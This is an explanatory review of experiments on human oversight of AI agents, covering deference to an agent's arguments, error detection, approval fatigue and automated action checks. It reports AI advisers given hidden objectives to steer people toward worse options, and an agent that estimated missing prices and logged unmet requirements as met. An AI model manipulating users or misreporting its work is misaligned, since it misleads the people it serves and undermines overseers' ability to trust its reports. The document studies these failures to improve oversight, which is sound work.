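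KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip decided, for each participant and each decision, which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to drop it if the data clearly favoured the other option. None of the participants guessed that the agent had these instructions.

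On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had registered four measures of the agent's influence, each comparing what participants did when the agent recommended one option with what they did when it recommended the other.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
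|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that the person's own estimate didn't support | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% are two measures of the same result. If the agent's preference determined 72% of the choices and the other 28% were fixed, half of that 28% would still match the agent by chance, because a fixed choice matches a coin flip half the time. The total is then 72% + 14% = 86%. This assumes that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent.

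The direct effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. The 95% interval calculated from the p-value is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the analysis behind it. The researchers hadn't planned this calculation, and with only 50 recommendations the 82% may be too high.

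The same could easily happen in a purchasing department. If the wholesaler's agent decides whether to rank suppliers by price or punctuality, it has largely chosen the supplier, even if the buyer feels free to pick anyone on the list.

### Why participants followed

In 77% of decisions, the agent argued for one option before the participant had taken a position. KIberblick notes that many participants probably had no opinion yet. The agent seldom explained why an expert might prefer the other option, and participants often didn't ask. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

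Taking a side before the agent argued only partly kept participants from following it. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% of the time when it agreed. The agent usually argued first, so these figures probably rest on no more than a few dozen choices.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest. A firm that asks its managers how much an agent influenced them, or reads their written reasons, may therefore miss that influence.

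The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis that suits the data. Such a choice could not explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the borderline result for the final recommendation deserves more caution.

KIberblick also reports the limits that the researchers acknowledge. They told the agent to take a side and used a single task with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The instruction to take a side matters less than it might appear, because an agent without it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents have consistent preferences too, though they may argue for them less persistently.

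A manager usually knows her own business better than these analysts knew agriculture, so she would more often start with a view. Her experience may still not protect her from the influence of a recommendation. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it influenced students'. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted that they had judged the property on its merits. According to 凤凰网, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed the result in the Anthropic trial, although a trial of 50 people would miss moderate differences between such groups.

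### Deference without error

The trial measured deference, the extent to which the agent's preference determined participants' choices. The results do not show that participants made mistakes. Both options were defensible, and the coin flip carried no information about which was better, so following the agent made the analyses neither better nor worse on average.

Accepting an agent's recommendation can be reasonable when its argument is sound. In this trial, a coin flip determined whether participants heard a sound argument for measuring yield per hectare or one for yield per unit of cost, and both groups accepted the argument they were given. Much of its force must have come from being the only one they heard. The trial can't separate participants whom the agent persuaded from those who simply went along with it.

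The main loss for a firm is independence among its analysts. When analysts work separately and disagree, they show their manager that the answer depends on assumptions. If they all share the premises of the same AI, as Foss fears, the manager loses that warning. A reviewer who looks for errors won't find the problem either, because the calculations can all be correct. Turner's test is better for managers. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusion.

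凤凰网 also reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, while the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. All 50 people in the trial had the agent, so the unaided analyses came from outside the randomised comparison, and the two groups may have differed in skill. Even so, a firm might sensibly accept some deference to the agent on judgement calls in return for far fewer technical mistakes, if someone then checks those calls separately.

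### Bad advice and good advice that people discount

People also follow advice when one option is plainly worse. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. One option was best given the conditions of the scenario. Participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again.

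Two of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. They raised the odds that a participant would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called one of these advisers helpful and 79% said the same of the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds* reports a larger experiment with 3,700 people, in which AI advice could improve people's choice of investment fund or worsen it.

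These were advisers for one-off personal choices. Most firms don't expect their own agent to work against them, but a supplier's agent might, and so might a purchasing tool whose vendor earns commission.

Doctors in a different experiment gave AI too little weight. In DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), 372 Danish general practitioners assessed the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test, a clear case of under-reliance because only the source of the information differed.

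The doctors had clinical experience with the condition and a familiar alternative, whereas the analysts were new to their subject and had an agent that gave them ready-made arguments. Those differences might explain why the doctors resisted and the analysts deferred, but none of these experiments varied them separately. A firm's buyers may therefore discount a sound forecast for a product they know well and accept a weak argument about one they don't.

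### Overriding a recommendation or handing over the decision

The analysts could reject anything the agent proposed. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested what changes when people can hand over the decision entirely. In their laboratory game, two firms each set a price from 0 to 5 every round. The 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less, and the firms split the customers if their prices were equal.

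The experiment had 300 participants in three groups of 100. One group set its own prices. People in the second could choose, at the start of each of five games, to receive recommendations, which they could change in any round. People in the third could choose to hand over all pricing for the whole game.

The program was an older kind of algorithm that had learned by playing against other algorithms and did not learn further during the experiment. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise it charged 1, which punished a rival for undercutting it. Two firms charging 4 earned 120 each per round. A firm that cut its price to 3 against the program earned 180, but in the next round the program charged 1, and a firm that matched it earned only 30. Undercutting therefore earned the firm 210 over two rounds instead of 240.

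People were much more willing to use the program when they could override it. On average, 82% adopted it in the recommendation group and 53% in the handover group. Adoption fell in both groups as they gained experience, by about two percentage points per game with recommendations and five with handover. The greater uptake didn't lead to higher prices.

| Average market price | First game | Last game |
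|---|---|---|
| No program available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Recommendations that people could override | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Full handover available | 3.16 | 2.72 |

People without the program learned to keep prices high. Those who received recommendations often undercut the recommended price and triggered the punishment. They then tended to follow the program's recommendation to lower the price to 1, but didn't reliably follow its recommendation to raise it back to 4. This resembles the buyer in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, who follows one step of a plan and skips the next. Customers gained from the overrides because the program's strategy amounted to collusion between the firms. Whether the overrides were mistakes therefore depends on whose interests count.

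A firm that judged its pricing tool by how many managers used it would have rated the recommendations a success. The result suggests that a right to override makes managers more comfortable with a system without necessarily improving their decisions. The game is weak evidence about AI agents in other respects, because the program showed a price without giving reasons for it, and many real pricing decisions depend less on one competitor's next move.

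In two experiments, Anthropic handed decisions over to AI agents completely. In one of them, Project Deal, agents traded goods on people's behalf. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that participants whose agents ran on Claude Haiku, a weaker model, got worse prices than those with the stronger Claude Opus. Participants' ratings of how fair their deals were hardly differed between the two models, at 4.06 and 4.05. Of 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred the run with the weaker agent. A manager's satisfaction with an agent is therefore poor evidence that it negotiates well, and the firm would need to compare prices.

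In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, and each had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading tastes. An agent then traded on their behalf. When agent and person each ranked the same ten books, their rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from a random ranking. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but attributes most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited information about the people they represented. A purchasing manager would face the same difficulty if she wanted an agent to weigh price against a long relationship with a supplier. Before handing over the negotiation, she would have to put into words preferences she normally applies case by case.

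People can also delegate more than they notice while remaining formally in charge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more. Still, many managers face this trade-off between finishing more work and producing valid work when their targets reward the amount finished.

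### Designing advice for the person who receives it

Most developers build a recommendation system to be right as often as possible. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that this is the wrong target when a person makes the final decision. They divide the outcome into two parts:

result = result of carrying out every recommendation + gain or loss from people's departures from them.

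A developer who focuses only on accuracy can produce an accurate system that people use badly. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together. The combination did best in only 16. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

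McLaughlin and Spiess asked online participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied which recommendation algorithm each person received. These conventional algorithms could recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation. The best one was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People who used it made better decisions than both people without help and the best algorithm working alone.

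An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a manager assesses 100 applicants. She is sure about 60 of them and gets 54 of those right. She is unsure about the other 40 and gets 22 right. Program A is right 75% of the time in both groups. Program B focuses on the applicants she is unsure about and is right 85% of the time on them, but only 60% on the others.

| Correct decisions | Manager sure (60) | Manager unsure (40) | Total |
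|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Program A alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Program B alone | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Manager, using A when unsure | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Manager, using B when unsure | 54 | 34 | 88 |

Program B makes worse decisions than program A but is the better adviser, provided the manager ignores it when she is sure. Suppose she instead gives way in 60% of the disagreements about applicants she is sure about, too, as the analysts did when Anthropic's agent contradicted them. If her mistakes and the program's are unrelated, her total with B falls to about 77, barely above her total alone. Her total with A falls to about 79, which makes A the better adviser.

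A program that made no recommendation when she was sure would avoid this loss, and she would get 88 right with B even if she followed every recommendation it made. To withhold recommendations in this way, the firm has to know which cases she handles well. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the system on people's past mistakes as well as outcomes. An AI agent could similarly leave routine reorders of a familiar product to the buyer and advise mainly on products where her record is poor.

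The experiment used a simulated task with online participants, who have less at stake than a manager who will work with the person she hires. Hiring outcomes also take longer to appear and are less certain than the experiment's scores, so an employer would need years of records to learn which applicants its managers misjudge.

### When the advice changes

An agent that monitors conditions will often change its recommendation after the manager has already made the decision. None of these experiments tested that situation directly. The closest evidence is on how people respond to an adviser as they gain experience with it.

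In the pricing game, adoption declined over time even though the program's strategy stayed the same. Normann and colleagues link their work to research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Those experiments used statistical models, which couldn't explain what had gone wrong.

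People can also respond sensibly when an AI adviser fails. At the end of the heart-sound trial that Neely describes, anyone who copied the AI would have scored zero, but both groups of physicians got more than half of the answers right. Many had evidently stopped following the AI, though too late or too inconsistently to avoid losses.

A revised recommendation is harder to interpret than a mistake. In the stock-ordering example, the agent orders 164 units after a strong week and 93 after a normal one. A buyer might conclude that the agent was wrong the first time and start to ignore it. But 164 may have been a reasonable order given that week's information, and an agent that never changed its recommendation would be worse. She might equally assume that every revision reflects better information and stop asking what changed. Algorithm aversion predicts the first reaction and the Anthropic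 trial predicts the second, so the existing experiments give companies no firm basis for predicting how a buyer will react.

The agent can also change its reasons while its recommendation stays the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by giving each participant three AI advisers built from that person's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants then chose which adviser they would consult, let draft a message for review, or let act for them. The study compares different advisers, but researchers could use the same method to study one adviser that changes its recommendation, its reasons or both.

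To test revisions in a firm, researchers could show one group of buyers only the new order, a second group the old and new orders, and a third group both orders and the evidence behind the change. Half of the revisions would respond to a real shift in demand and half to noise. A presentation would be useful if it led buyers to accept more of the revisions based on real shifts without accepting more of those based on noise. The overall acceptance rate would not measure this, because a buyer who approved everything would score highest.

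### Judging first

If people defer because the agent argues first, an obvious remedy is to ask for their own judgement before they see its advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose this, along with having the agent present the best case for each option. Their trial tested neither remedy, but its results give some indication of how much the first might help. People who had already taken a side switched in about 7% of cases when the agent agreed with them and 60% when it didn't. Because the agent's option was chosen by coin flip, it matched their view about half the time, so they ended up with its option in about 77% of cases, compared with 86% across all decisions. Even this modest difference may overstate the benefit, because people probably took a side on the questions where they had the strongest views.

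The experiment with hidden objectives gives another reason for caution. Its participants rated every option before they consulted the adviser, and many still moved towards a worse one. No group skipped the first rating, so the shift might have been even larger without it. The heart-sound trial compared forming a view first with not doing so, and found no overall improvement.

These results don't rule out a benefit for experienced managers. A buyer who has ordered garden furniture for ten summers has more to write down than a physician guessing at an unfamiliar sound. If she writes only a number, she may abandon it when the agent produces three fluent paragraphs. If she also records her reason and what would change her mind, she can compare these with the agent's argument.

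An early judgement is also useful for measurement, whether or not it improves the decision. Researchers on advice use a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (recommendation − first choice).

If the buyer first writes 120 units, the agent recommends 164 and she orders 150, the weight is 30 ÷ 44, or about 0.68. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Over many orders, the firm can compare the weight she gives to recommendations that turn out well and to those that turn out badly. If the two are equal, she isn't telling good advice from bad.

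When a choice has two defensible options, the firm can have the agent present the case for both in random order and record how often the manager picks the one she read first. If she does so 60% of the time, the order determines about 20% of her choices. At 86%, it would determine 72%.

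## Experiments on checking an agent's work and approving its actions

The analysts in Anthropic's trial chose between defensible options, so nobody could count their mistakes. Other researchers have planted a mistake in an agent's work, or a harmful action among its requests for approval, and recorded whether people noticed.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it properly. Most had adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several only realised that they had stopped checking when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

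The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run their own examples and question the agent before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

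Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Step | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps. Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. The largest loss came from checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the program was meant to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the mistake, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance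 should have been zero.

The wholesaler's buyer faces the same problem when the agent proposes ordering 164 units after a strong week. She can confirm that 271 − 107 is 164, but that doesn't test the forecast behind the 271. Breaking down the week's sales by customer does test the forecast, because it shows that one customer bought 40 units for a wedding.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were only slightly higher when they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the fix itself.

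Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Finding a defect may make people feel thorough, so this doesn't prove that they could have told beforehand which check was inadequate. A firm would still learn more by asking a manager what she checked than by asking how sure she is. It would learn little from monitoring her keyboard. People who fixed the defect weren't typing 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking.

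Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people called themselves beginners and seven called themselves advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this also holds in purchasing, reviewers who know a firm's suppliers and products would be a better choice than those who only have experience with agents.

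Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% average is not a general detection rate. A different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

### What the reviewer sees

Better displays might direct people to the right evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, completes tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots. Its tasks, such as comparing prices, are closer to a manager's work than programming is.

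In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the logs long and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

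For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

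People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but hides the wrong number that one of them produced. With the list, people instead check whether the result meets each requirement. However, the tasks differed between displays, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six answers out of 23, so easier tasks or luck could explain it.

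In the third study, which was a fairer test, the researchers combined the list with the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original log and four with this redesigned display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
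| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts of wrong answers caught, which follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, show that the redesign didn't help people find more mistakes. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. People found mistakes about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few participants the 95% interval for this effect includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

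The researchers suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to this confidence. A requirement received a tick whenever the agent logged it as met, even if it was not. The checklist therefore repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. If the wholesaler's approval screen shows a tick beside "supplier can deliver by Friday", the tick should be based on the supplier's confirmation, not the agent's summary.

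A list of assumptions can still be useful where no answer is wrong. Aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed this in the first study wanted the cost calculated differently, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent had made that choice for them, and listing it as an assumption gives a manager the chance to make it herself.

### Approving one action at a time

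People reviewing a finished answer can decide how long to spend on it, but an agent that asks permission for each action interrupts them repeatedly, and almost every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding exercise with Claude Code, which asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, the approval was recorded but had no other effect.

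The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This is direct experimental evidence of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, though tiredness may not be the whole explanation. Someone who has seen 50 safe requests also has some reason to expect the next one to be safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 requests, or whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so testers with long sessions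 may have differed from the rest to begin with.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files. They knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know which behaviour was under study. People protecting their own work would probably do better, though they would need to be more than six times as vigilant to match the automated check.

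Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the experiment. This is a more serious gap because a check that blocked every command would score 100% and still be useless.

Combining the automated check with the testers' review would have helped very little in this case. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to pay close attention, but the experiment didn't test occasional reviews.

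The result also casts doubt on whether people reliably catch obvious disasters. In the wholesaler's example, the less observant buyer's reviews gained the firm €40 per order, assuming she caught half of the rare €2 million mistakes. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of clearly dangerous commands that the testers caught, her reviews lose the firm €33 per order. An absurd quantity may be easier to spot than a dangerous command, but the firm shouldn't assume so without testing.

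### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies give their agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes in full an experiment in which labelling an agent an "AI employee" made no difference, on average, to how many errors people found in a document. Two other accounts based on this experiment do report a difference. Fortune (2026) says that people who believed an "AI employee" had written a document found fewer of its errors, and *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction at 18%.

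813 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same for everyone.

In the AI-tool group, managers found 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the passages they flagged were not errors. The researchers combined both measures into an accuracy score from 0 to 1. The AI-tool group scored 0.48, and neither of the other labels changed the score by more than 0.003.

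The effect appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. Of the 1,261 managers in an initial survey, 23% worked at such companies. At these companies, the AI-employee label lowered managers' accuracy score by 0.07, or 16%, from 0.44. It also shifted about nine percentage points of the responsibility for the documents away from the manager, mostly to the AI. The human-employee label produced no such fall in accuracy.

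Wiles and colleagues suggest that calling an AI an "employee" rather than a tool matters only where the label is believable. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool sees the budget as her own work, but one who receives it from an "employee" may feel that she is supervising someone else's. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass recounts an interview in which a manager described colleagues asking why "Kevin", the company's AI agent, had made a mistake.

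This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. If the 23% share held among the final participants, only about 60 managers in each group worked at companies with agents on the organisation chart. The researchers randomised only the label each manager saw, and the companies with agents on the chart were larger and the participants from them more junior. Company size, the technology industry and daily AI use didn't explain the pattern, but the researchers report no similar check for seniority. They asked about organisation charts before the experiment, which suggests that they had the comparison in mind, but the public part of their advance registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, doesn't mention it, and the detailed plan isn't public.

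The same managers asked for a second reviewer more often when they saw the AI-employee label, with requests rising from 50% to about 72%. Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that they were "kicking it down the road". However, the label improved these managers' decisions about when to ask, according to the experiment's scoring. It rewarded managers who asked for help after finding fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who asked after finding more. The share who chose correctly rose by about 17 percentage points. Asking for help after a poor review is useful only if the second reviewer checks the work properly instead of assuming that the first one did.

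Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The experiment didn't test this, but having an owner would at least prevent a manager from holding an agent like "Kevin" responsible.

### Which designs improved detection

Reviewers improved most clearly when they were given evidence they didn't have to produce themselves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants readily identified the faulty code when the supplied tests failed. A purchasing system could similarly flag any order that is more than three times the product's usual quantity, or that relies on a delivery date the supplier hasn't confirmed. Such rules find only problems someone has anticipated, and participants in the same experiment often took passing the tests as proof that nothing else was wrong. Each flag should therefore name the condition it tests, so that reviewers don't mistake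 its absence for general approval.

A visible failure did little to improve people's later checks. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast the effect fades, but it suggests that a firm can't rely on one visible mistake to keep its managers alert for long.

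Feedback on their own reviews may have helped participants more. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They ran additional checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after failing a task they had thought was correct. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. Managers could get the same kind of feedback from the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose, if the firm shows them which errors they missed rather than only recording a score.

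Anthropic's automated check found many more dangerous commands than people did, but such commands are a recognisable type of action. A similar check could stop an agent from deleting supplier records or paying an unknown account. It would be much less suited to catching an order for 164 units that is wrong because of a wedding, since the order itself doesn't look dangerous.

The redesigned display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study is the clearest case of a design raising users' confidence without helping them catch more errors. Participants liked it and relied heavily on its list of requirements, so a firm that judged such a screen by managers' opinions would probably adopt it. A better test would show managers a mix of right and wrong recommendations and compare how many wrong ones they catch with each screen. It should also record how confident they are in the wrong ones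 they accept, because a manager who is sure of a wrong recommendation is less likely to recheck it.

Approval screens could also show the consequences of an action more clearly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files and found that approval requests often showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stating whether an action can be undone. A buyer could then approve cancellable orders quickly and review more carefully those she can't cancel.

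Some risks appear only across several requests. An agent with a €5,000 spending limit might place three €4,000 orders with the same supplier, each within its authority. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses such cases with an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. For the third order, the buyer would see a total commitment of €12,000.

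### From programming to management

Programmers can check an agent's work by running the code, an advantage that managers usually lack. A test with a charge and an equal refund, for example, shows directly whether the program subtracts refunds. A buyer can check the arithmetic, the supplier's message and the sales history, but she will learn whether the sales forecast was right only after the goods have arrived. Her order may also be harder to undo than a change to saved code, which is easy to restore, because the supplier may refuse to take back 164 garden chairs.

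Requirements are also less clear in management. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had a written brief for every task, so a careful reader could find the broken rule. A buyer's requirements may include an informal promise to a long-standing supplier or a plan to close a shop that the agent doesn't know about. She could use this information to spot a mistake, but only if she thinks to compare it with the order.

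A buyer may also find an order easier to judge than a programmer finds a command. An order for 4,000 units stands out to anyone who normally buys 400, whereas a short command can run a long program that the person approving it never sees. The testers' 13.6% may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate for a buyer who reviews orders in her own field.

The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment are a closer match, since they reviewed familiar kinds of documents. A detection rate of 41% would be above the 27% at which review breaks even in the wholesaler's example, while 13.6% would be far below it. But they were looking for errors in a text rather than judging whether a plan was wise, and they had no other work to do during the 20 minutes.

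Most of these experiments also made mistakes much more common than they would be at work. A third of the programming tasks had a silent defect, half of the answers in the final display study were wrong, and the managers reviewed documents that all contained errors. People did worst in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The tasks differed in too many other ways to attribute this to rarity alone, but a buyer whose agent is wrong once in 20 orders has less reason to stay alert than most of these participants had.

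A firm that measures its own managers should therefore keep planted errors rare. If it plants one in every 100 orders, a buyer who reviews 16 orders a day will take about six months to see 20 planted errors. Pooling results from several buyers would give an estimate sooner but would not show which buyers need help.

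## Working deployments: usage records, interviews, surveys and incidents

In an experiment, researchers plant errors and can count how many of them people miss. Usage records cover people doing their own work, sometimes over millions of actions. They show what people approved but not whether they should have, because nobody has marked each action right or wrong. The largest sets of records come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it studies, and most of the users in them are programmers.

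### From approving steps to watching the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the program asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

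Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Both changes fit a move from a human in the loop, who approves every action, to a human on the loop, who lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can stop it by refusing permission. Anthropic concludes that experienced users trust the agent more but still monitor it actively.

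That may be right, but the switch to automatic approval could produce the same figures without anyone watching more closely. Suppose people at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If 20% of turns use automatic approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, it is 9%. The real difference between the two ways of working is probably less than 21-fold, so some increase in vigilance is possible, but the interruption rate alone doesn't prove it. The experienced group also excludes people who disliked the agent and gave up early.

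Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so there is often little time to intervene.

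On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of all the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to ask for approval of an action. Choosing between approaches gives a manager more influence than approving one step, although the agent still selects which approaches to offer. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

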